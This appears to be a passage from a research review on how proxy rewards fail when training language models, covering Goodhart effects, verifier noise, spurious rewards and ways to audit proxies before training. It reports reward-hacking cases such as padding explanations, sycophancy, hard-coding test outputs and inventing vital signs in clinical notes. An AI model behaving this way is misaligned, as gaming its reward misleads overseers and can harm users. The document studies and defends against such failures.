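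Laidlaw and colleagues tested five settings: chat, a small grid world, and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour, yet optimising the proxy without a penalty left the policy worse than it started. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. The policy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

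In chat, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation among runs. Both results with a penalty use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer cannot find without measuring the true reward.

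Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy. Their policies did better in the worst case than Laidlaw and colleagues' policies, as expected from training for it. The developer still has to choose r. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose 0.4 for chat, which is too low for either bound to guarantee a gain even from best-of-4.

Correlation thus explains why so many proxies help at first, but it does little to prevent them from failing later. This fits the cases, such as ROUGE, whose agreement with people fell to chance once a better policy wrote the summaries. Few of the studies measured the correlation on the original policy's outputs, so the seven proxies cannot be ranked by it.

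### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

The correlation between a proxy and the true value weights outputs by how common they are, but optimisation favours the outputs with the highest proxy scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied these high-scoring outputs in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

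When proxy scores have heavy tails, a policy can get a huge proxy reward while staying very close to the original policy. Suppose one in a million of the original policy's outputs scores above 1,000. If the new policy produces such outputs 1% of the time, its average proxy reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. If one output in 10¹² scores above a million, producing such outputs once in 100,000 times gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, scoring above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

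When a proxy's extreme scores come from error, optimizing for them may not improve the true value at all, even with a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this independence probably fails in practice. Answer length is a counterexample, because padding an answer makes it worse while increasing the error in many proxies' scores.

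The scores of two trained reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that scored about 1.9 points above ordinary text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

Most training-free proxies have a maximum score, so their high scores can't be heavy-tailed. BLEU, cosine similarity, classifier probabilities and ordinary rubric scores cannot exceed 1, and log-probabilities cannot exceed 0. Self-certainty is an exception in principle, since it grows without limit as the probability of any token approaches zero. GRPO also limits the effect of an extreme score, because no output in a group of eight can have an advantage above about 2.6.

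Several of these proxies failed badly even though their scores have a ceiling. A ceiling limits how far a bad output can be overrated, but a rare output that is modestly overrated can still come to dominate. These proxies' success therefore depends mainly on how many of their top-scoring outputs are bad. In Cui and colleagues' collapsed distillation run, the highest-scoring responses were already the most repetitive before training. The cases strongly support the importance of this property, although the heavy-tail theorem does not explain these proxies' failures.

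If the trouble lies among unusual outputs with high scores, a developer can subtract a penalty for being unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this for best-of-n. They trained a small network on the policy's ordinary responses to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for them. On unfamiliar responses the small network makes larger errors, so its error serves as the penalty. The score is then

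reward − λ · (prediction error),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's selected answer was right. BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Score used to select (accuracy, %) | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
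| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the drop on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, which the small network had not been trained on, ignoring the reward model worked best. Choosing the most typical answer resembles a majority vote, so it should suit problems with one right answer better than creative writing. The small network needs no preference labels, and the same penalty could in principle be combined with BLEU or a prompted judge, but the experiments tested it only with trained reward models.

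### Spread of scores within a group

A proxy can rank outputs perfectly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise a policy's reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance of the proxy's scores among the original policy's outputs, averaged over prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The reason is that reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs whose scores are above average. When all the scores are nearly equal, each update is tiny.

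Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A proxy that gives three outputs 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may order them perfectly, yet a policy trained on those scores may learn almost nothing. It may learn quickly from a less accurate proxy with wider gaps. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that improves the policy more slowly than some almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate reward gives a high score to one good output and misranks nearly everything else.

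The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model serving as the true reward. The rewards included five trained reward models, the true reward, and a compressed version of the true reward that kept its ranking but reduced the gaps between scores.

| Reward used in training | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0 |
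| Reward model trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the reward models worked better than training on the true reward. In longer runs, the reward models' advantage faded and the true reward could start to fall. Across only a handful of rewards, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two.

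A wide spread doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the widest spread raised that model's score the most but did not produce the best policies. Spread doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate proxy is always the best choice for this method.

The likelihood rewards are a natural test of this theory. A reference answer's probability and log-probability rank any set of reasoning samples identically, so the two rewards are equally accurate. But on long proofs, where the probabilities are all close to zero, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' policies learned only when rewarded with the log-probability, partly because its update includes a supervised term.

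GRPO's rescaling can amplify small differences between scores, but when scores are tied there is no difference to amplify. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Because a program could list every valid reason, they could compute the true quality of each explanation exactly. Training on this exact reward raised quality from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. A proxy that checked only whether the answer correctly said "allow" or "block" soon gave every output full marks. It provided no signal in 137 of 150 steps, and quality drifted down to 0.714.

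The cases therefore suggest that a proxy's scores need enough spread to distinguish the current policy's outputs. Spread may also explain how Kim and Seo's formula trained good policies despite scoring poorly on RewardBench, but they did not measure it.

### Random and systematic errors

Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about how many mistakes a reward can contain before training suffers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test-case results. When they reversed all the results for a random 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached with correct results. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and substantial at 40%. They warn against treating any of these rates as a safe threshold. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain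 of 1.8, and the test set had only 90 problems.

Training tolerates this noise because the average advantage still points in the right direction. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20% noise, it is 60% of its correct size.

Reversing individual outputs independently did more damage, with a 10% reversal rate lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. This is probably because a group of eight correct programs should give no signal, but falsely rejecting one of them produces a strong penalty against that program.

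Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random reward errors with systematic ones, which depend on the prompt and the output. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact checker for the true reward and adding one kind of error at a time.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses random verdicts | Slower learning |
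| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses |

When the checker rejected a format, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. But when the checker accepted nearly correct answers, almost every output earned the full reward by about step 50, and learning stopped.

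The two keywords led to different results because they came with different behaviour. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to use the word "python", the models wrote code they could not run and then gave an arbitrary answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The initial error rate does not predict such a collapse, because an error that is rare at first can become universal.

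Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, which resolves most of the conflict. Egashira and colleagues also found that random errors mainly slow learning, and Plesner and colleagues got poor results with a realistic source of systematic error. The best score was only 70.4% when a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results, compared with 87.1% when a 30-billion-parameter model did. Random errors can also do serious harm, as with a Llama model cited in the survey that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

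The reassuring results on random noise mostly don't apply to training-free proxies, because these proxies make systematic errors. BLEU, an embedding or a classifier gives the same output the same score every time, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors. A judge that samples its verdicts adds some randomness, but it still favors confident phrases or long answers. Yang and colleagues dropped rubric criteria at random, which can be seen as an attempt to make a systematic error less predictable.

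Arunkumar and colleagues saw the same contrast using their exact measure of quality. Random errors in reading the model's explanations weakened learning, while a proxy that rewarded including enough valid reasons without penalising irrelevant ones taught the model to pad. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features of the request, though only three decided the outcome. The proxy score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Padding also inflated scores based on recall, emotion words and rubrics, so among all these properties, the evidence is strongest for the danger of systematic overrating.

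A proxy that systematically underrates good outputs is safer than one that overrates bad ones, as Huang and colleagues also found in games, but it can still do harm. Abandoning an underrated format does no harm in arithmetic, but avoiding text about minorities to satisfy a toxicity classifier does.

### Whether the proxy did the work

A proxy's properties can explain a good result only if the proxy caused it, and that has to be checked. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), GRPO improved one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at mathematics almost regardless of the reward. The model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training.

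| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random, half of responses rewarded | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The results depended on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, though random rewards helped the smaller models less. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

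Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math models often write Python code while solving a problem, even though they can't run it. The table shows each model's accuracy with and without code, and how its overall accuracy changed when the researchers forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) | Change when forced to use code (points) |
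|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B, fine-tuned | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.0 | – | – | −21.6 |

Training on random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing code to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it. Rewarding the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. Rewarding the same word destroyed accuracy in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, so the effect of a reward error depends on what the policy does to trigger it.

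Random rewards favour no response on average, so their effect must come from the algorithm. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, the rule in GRPO that ignores further change once a token's probability has moved by more than, say, 20% in one round of updates. Clipping limits both increases and decreases for an unlikely token, but only decreases for a token with a probability of 0.9, because its upper limit would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does. When the researchers turned clipping off, the consistent improvement disappeared.

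Other researchers suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not a Llama chat model, and attributed the gains to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation shortcuts inside the network. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, partly fit this explanation. Training without true answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and training with true answers did clearly better. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on training data that it considers free of overlap with Qwen's, so memorisation may not fully explain the effect. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that such rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, so the effect isn't strictly limited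 to Qwen.

This problem most weakens the evidence for confidence rewards. Shao and colleagues repeated test-time training with majority votes on other model families and often found no gain. RENT's comparison with a formatting reward rules out one alternative explanation, but a comparison with a random reward would test for more. The evidence is stronger for the likelihood of a known answer, which worked on Llama and Gemma as well as Qwen. BLEU beat random rewards in a direct test, while a random verifier accounted for part of Gorbett and Shirazi's gain.

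A useful control changes only the reward and keeps the model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same. Shuffling the proxy's own scores among the outputs in each group is a stricter control than drawing random numbers, because it preserves the spread of the scores and any ties while removing any connection to quality. Any improvement that remains after shuffling did not come from how the proxy ranked the outputs.

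## Finding a proxy's failures before training on it

Training a policy to find out whether a proxy is bad takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually take pairs of outputs that people have already compared and count how often the proxy prefers the same one. This helps only if the count predicts how good the trained policy will be, which few experiments have tested.

### Agreement with people and the result of training

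Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, ran the most direct test. They used each of nine trained reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The untrained model answered 8,000 prompts 16 times each, and the researchers used DPO to train each copy on the answers its reward model scored highest. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons. The best copy was rated 1216, against 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine were rated between 1172 and 1176, no better than before training.

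Frick and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would have predicted these ratings, using 16,038 other Arena votes on answers from 20 chatbots. Accuracy, the share of individual pairs that a reward model gets right, was the best predictor. Spearman and Kendall correlations, which measure whether a reward model puts the 20 chatbots in the right order, barely predicted them. On hard prompts, the ranking from one of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but the model got only 56.6% of individual pairs right, and the copy trained on it ended with a rating of 1173. Averaging over thousands of answers cancels errors that matter a lot when the proxy judges one answer at a time.

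The correlation with the final ratings rose further, to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, however good the proxy is elsewhere. With only nine reward models, though, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96.

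Accuracy also does not show why a scorer agrees with people. On hard prompts, a scorer based only on length agreed with people 59.8% of the time, more often than five trained reward models on the same list. Yet one of those five produced the fourth-best copy. On questions with checkable answers, the length scorer was right only 46% of the time.

None of the nine was training-free. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, got 67.7% of the hard pairs right, slightly more than the best trained reward model (66.6%), but nobody trained a copy on its choices. Also, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing new answers.

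Later evidence is no more encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. It compares their ranking on three benchmarks with the ranking of the policies they produce under PPO. The Spearman correlations were 0.03 and 0.14 for the two older benchmarks and 0.37 for the new one. These values all match multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were ranked. With so few, even 0.37 is compatible with no relationship.

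The answers in public benchmarks may also be quite unlike those the policy will write, as Razin and colleagues point out. A developer therefore needs tests built for the task at hand.

### An audit with a known true reward

Such a test is hard to evaluate when nobody can measure the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues could measure it exactly in their access-rule task, where rules decide on an AI agent's request using ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to check them all. For every request, the program finds each minimal reason, a set of features that settles the decision by itself but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

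The policy explains a decision in a few sentences, and a program extracts the features the explanation cites. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one minimal reason's features that the explanation cites. The true reward is 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight features, three of which belong to a minimal reason, has a precision of 0.375. With perfect recall and no penalties, its true reward is 0.55.

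The researchers then spoiled this reward in seven ways:

- The outcome-only score checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency score measures how far the cited features settle the decision, so citing everything earns full marks.
- The recall-only score uses R and leaves out P.
- Extraction noise switches each feature between "cited" and "not cited" with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
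- The coarse score treats related features as interchangeable.
- The stale score relies on a rule list from which one rule is missing.
- The judge score has a language model, Claude Haiku, extract the cited features.

Arunkumar and colleagues ran the first audit before any training, and it needed no policy. For each of 60 requests, a template produced six explanations of known quality: one was faithful, one gave half of the reason, one cited every feature, one stated only the decision, one stated the wrong decision, and one cited only irrelevant features. For each spoiled score, they calculated the selection error and the average gap (proxy score minus true reward). A positive gap means the proxy is optimistic. A second audit, on the rule lists used for training, supplied the gaps below and the figures for the judge. They ran it after the policies in the table had trained but before repeating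 the experiment.

Each training run lasted 150 steps and started from the same 4-billion-parameter policy, whose true quality was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Score used in training | Selection error, first audit | Selection error, second audit | Average gap | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
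| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
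| Judge | – | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues sort the results into four outcomes, the first of which is hacking. The policy trained on the sufficiency score padded its explanations with irrelevant features, which raised the proxy score to 0.940 while true quality fell. Recall-only training had the same effect. The explanations cited more features but used slightly fewer words, so a developer who watched only for growing length would have missed the problem.

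The second outcome is starvation, which happened under the outcome-only score because nearly all its scores soon tied. The third is dilution, in which noise weakens the training signal without pushing the policy towards any particular fault. In the fourth, the error is harmless. The stale score was far too low on average, but it still ranked most explanations correctly, and a group-based algorithm learns mainly from the ranking.

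### Why the direction of the error matters

An optimistic error gives the policy something to aim for. If citing every feature earns full marks, each update makes that behaviour more common. A pessimistic error withholds reward from some good outputs, which wastes part of the signal but seldom teaches a new fault. Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the relation as

damage ≈ b · s · u,

where damage is the true quality lost relative to training on the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the scores in a group differ. The fitted value of b was 1.81 for optimistic proxies and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.21, and the measured damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only score it gives 0.07, less than half of the measured 0.16.

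These runs alone support an asymmetry less strongly than the two slopes suggest. The recall-only score and 15% noise had the same selection error, 0.19, and led to similar losses: 0.18 for the recall-only score, and 0.19 and 0.22 for the noise. The optimistic proxy looks worse only after weighting by u, because its scores tied in half of the steps. The 15% noise also left the policy below its starting quality, so "dilution" understates the effect.

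A replication with a different software implementation provides better evidence. Recall-only training lowered quality by 0.122 and sufficiency training by 0.083, while 15% noise reduced it by only 0.018. The sufficiency score overstated true quality in every configuration. Training on it lowered quality in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

The size of the damage did not replicate. Sufficiency training had caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but the losses in the new runs were between 0.017 and 0.096, and the slopes fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The researchers tested the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision of the weights and the length of the initial fine-tuning, and none of these explained the difference. The policy's starting ability mattered in one case, where a weak Phi-3.5-mini policy lost almost nothing under the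 sufficiency score while a better-prepared version of the same model lost 0.087. An attempt to repeat the training on 14 real access policies failed because the task was too easy for the scores to vary, although the audit gave similar readings on those policies.

The audit therefore predicts the kind of failure better than its size. It also fits the judge's result, unlike a simpler check made before training. In that check, the judge scored the policy's own explanations at 0.884 on average when they were worth 0.731, so the researchers expected hacking. But the policy trained on the judge did as well as those trained on the exact reward. This is consistent with the second audit, in which the judge's selection error was small and its average gap slightly negative. However, this was a single run, and the audit was done after it.

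### Labels where optimisation will lead

A probe set covers only the faults its author thought of. Reading the policy's own outputs could reveal others, but in the example where 1% of outputs are bad and overrated, 50 ordinary samples will probably include none of the bad ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues, who studied that example, ask which outputs an expert should label when labels are scarce. In their procedure, an expert labels n outputs drawn from some distribution ρ, and the developer uses the labels to repair the proxy, then trains the policy on the repaired version.

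Let h be the true reward and r the repaired proxy, and let π_h and π_r be the policies that are optimal for each under optimisation pressure β. Let J be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty. Then

J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

The left side is the regret, the loss from training on the repaired proxy instead of the true reward. Var_ρ(h − r) measures the remaining error on outputs drawn from ρ, and the coverage factor C measures how much training can magnify that error. C is the largest ratio π′(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y and all policies π′ that are optimal for some mixture of r and h. It is large when training might make common an output that ρ almost never produces.

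In the 1% example, a pressure of β = 5 raised the share of bad outputs to 60%. If the expert labels ordinary outputs and the repair changes nothing, C is 0.60/0.01 = 60. If the labelled outputs come from the policy already optimised against the proxy, C is only 2.5.

Nobody knows h in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that h and r both lie within a certain distance of the original proxy. They admit that a developer usually cannot verify this. They then prove that the ρ with the smallest worst-case C is the envelope, which gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability it would have under any policy optimised for a reward within that distance. To sample from the envelope, the developer first trains a policy on the unrepaired proxy, then randomly accepts or rejects its outputs, with a higher chance of accepting those the policy seldom produces.

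Envelope sampling can require far fewer labels than ordinary sampling. Suppose there are K distinct bad outputs with a combined share of ε, and labelling one fixes the proxy only on that output. Envelope sampling finds them all with a number of labels proportional to K log K, and no other distribution can do fundamentally better. Ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε times as many. With K = 100, ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees that about 1,540 labels are enough with envelope sampling. With ordinary sampling, about half of the bad outputs would still be unlabelled after 7,100 labels.

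An experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, closely matches this. A model answered 58 trivia questions, each time choosing between the right answer and a wrong one the user had suggested. The judge's instructions deliberately rewarded agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% afterwards. The error was still 33.5% with 256 labels on ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% with the same number on envelope samples. Covering all 116 answers, two per question, took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

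The second experiment is closer to practice. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from consultation transcripts, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored them for completeness. In one consultation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note contained invented values for blood pressure, heart rate and several other readings, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes, had a stronger model rewrite the judge's instructions using those labels, and trained on the new judge for 128 updates.

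| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs (%) | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6 | 0.651 |
| Eight ordinary notes labelled | 19.8 | 0.563 |
| Eight envelope notes labelled | 1.0 | 0.658 |

The quality difference between the last two rows has a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.150. Training on better-chosen labels prevented the harm but did not measurably improve the original model. GPT-5.6, not physicians, produced both the labels and the final grades.

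Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested a simpler method that did about as well as the envelope: labelling outputs straight from the policy trained on the unrepaired judge, with no acceptance step. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes contained three or more invented vital signs with ordinary labels, compared with 4 with envelope labels and 1 with the simpler method. In the sycophancy task, the simpler method reached an error of 4.8% after 256 labels, slightly behind the envelope. It failed in a simulation with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated by very different amounts, because the optimised policy mostly produced the most overrated one and the labels corrected little else. For most developers, the practical lesson is to do a short trial run on the proxy and carefully read the outputs. The envelope is worth the additional work if they suspect several faults of unequal strength.

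### Searching for bad outputs with high scores

The search can also be more aggressive. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one policy, the Hacker, to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model. A small network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

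R(x, y) + λ · log A,

with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. It gains by scoring highly and by escaping detection, and the Auditor keeps training on the responses that escape.

The reward model's score barely separated good answers from exploits at the top of its range. Among 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that all scored above 0.85, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89. They are close partly because only high-scoring responses were selected, but the Auditor averaged 0.89 for the same genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. In the programming task, where a model can cheat by hard-coding the results of visible tests, one plot of high-scoring answers contained 2 genuine solutions and 303 exploits.

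Much of the total gain came from finding the exploits. Ordinary PPO raised a Llama model's sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples before PPO limited it to 43.1%, and using the Auditor to reduce the reward of suspicious responses during training limited it to 36.4%. The search still has to cover each kind of task, because an Auditor trained on sycophancy or length was little better than chance at recognising cheating in code.

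Only the search step of this method works for most training-free proxies. A policy can search for bad outputs that score highly under any proxy, including BLEU, but the Auditor needs a network with accessible activations. BLEU has no network, and commercial judges do not usually expose their activations. For those proxies, people have to read the outputs the search finds.

Editing outputs by hand or with a program takes fewer resources than training a Hacker. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses controlled edits to distinguish score increases that might come from better content from those that might come from something exploitable, such as formatting in a text or a bug in a physics simulator. If adding headings and bold type to an answer raises its score as much as correcting a mistake does, a policy will probably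 learn to add headings.

*RubricRobustness* (2026) instead damages answers to test language models that grade against a rubric. It reverses the meaning of statements, deletes parts of the answer and adds irrelevant text. A sound proxy should give a lower score after each of these edits. The same edits work for almost any proxy that scores text, and a developer can apply them to existing reference answers without new labels. The 202 pairs of clean and faulty images used to test image scorers serve the same purpose.

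### A worked audit

Suppose a shoe shop wants to train a small model to answer customers' questions. It has a reference answer for each question and plans to use the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer and the reference as the reward. The example and its numbers are invented.

The developer starts with one question about returns, for which the reference answer is "You can return unworn shoes within 30 days for a refund. Sale shoes can only be exchanged." The developer writes ten answers with known faults, and an employee grades them from 0 to 1. The developer puts the cosine c on the same scale using (c − 0.40) / 0.50, which maps unrelated text to 0 and an accurate paraphrase to 1.

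| Probe | True quality | Cosine | Rescaled score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate paraphrase | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Accurate but very short | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| Accurate, plus an irrelevant paragraph | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Accurate, but states everything three times | 0.6 | 0.91 | 1.02 | +0.42 |
| Leaves out the rule on sale shoes | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| Tells the customer to contact the shop | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
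| Gives 60 days instead of 30 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.04 | +0.84 |
| Restates the question | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Denies that unworn shoes can be returned | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| Unrelated text | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ten answers make 45 pairs. The last two answers have the same true quality, which leaves 44 pairs. In 14 of these the worse answer has the higher cosine, so the selection error is 14/44, or 0.32. The average gap is +0.30, so the proxy scores answers too high on average. The wrong number of days accounts for six of the 14 mistakes, the false denial for four and the repetition for three.

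The first of these faults is easy to repair. The developer adds a rule that assigns 0.40, the cosine of unrelated text, to any answer containing a number that is not in the reference. Ten pairs are now in the wrong order and one is tied, so the selection error is 10.5/44, or 0.24, and the average gap falls to +0.19. The proxy is still optimistic and slightly more error-prone than the sufficiency score that Arunkumar and colleagues' policies exploited.

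The developer repeats the exercise on about 60 questions, covering delivery, sizes and complaints as well as returns, and looks at the weakest category as well as the average. Some probes should be equally good answers in different words. Malik and colleagues include such cases in their benchmark and check that the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among right ones. In GRPO, any spread in scores among equally good answers trains the model on differences that don't reflect quality.

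The next step is best-of-n sampling. The untrained policy writes 256 answers to each of 50 questions, and the repaired proxy picks the best of the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. An employee grades all 250 picks without seeing their scores.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
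| 64 | 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

As n increases, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality rises and then falls. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a standard error of 0.04. The improvement up to n = 16 and the later decline are then probably real, but the peak could lie anywhere from n = 4 to n = 64. The correlation bound could not have shown in advance whether true quality would improve at n = 16, because it guarantees an improvement there only for correlations above 0.76.

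The 50 winners at n = 256 deserve the closest reading because they are the easiest available preview of what a model trained on this proxy would write. Suppose eight of them recite every policy the shop has when only one answers the question, a fault that no probe covered. If this fault occurs in 0.3% of ordinary answers, someone reading 50 of those would have only a 14% chance of seeing it at all. The developer adds a probe for it, lowers the reward for sentences that match nothing in the reference, and runs the audit again.

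The last step is a stopping rule, fixed before training begins. If the second audit gives a similar curve, the developer could use this one:

1. Train until the average proxy score reaches 0.80, where true quality peaked under best-of-n.
2. From then on, grade 50 new answers every 25 steps.
3. Stop when two successive checks fall at least 0.06 below the best result so far, and keep the best checkpoint. The threshold is one standard error of the difference between two such averages.

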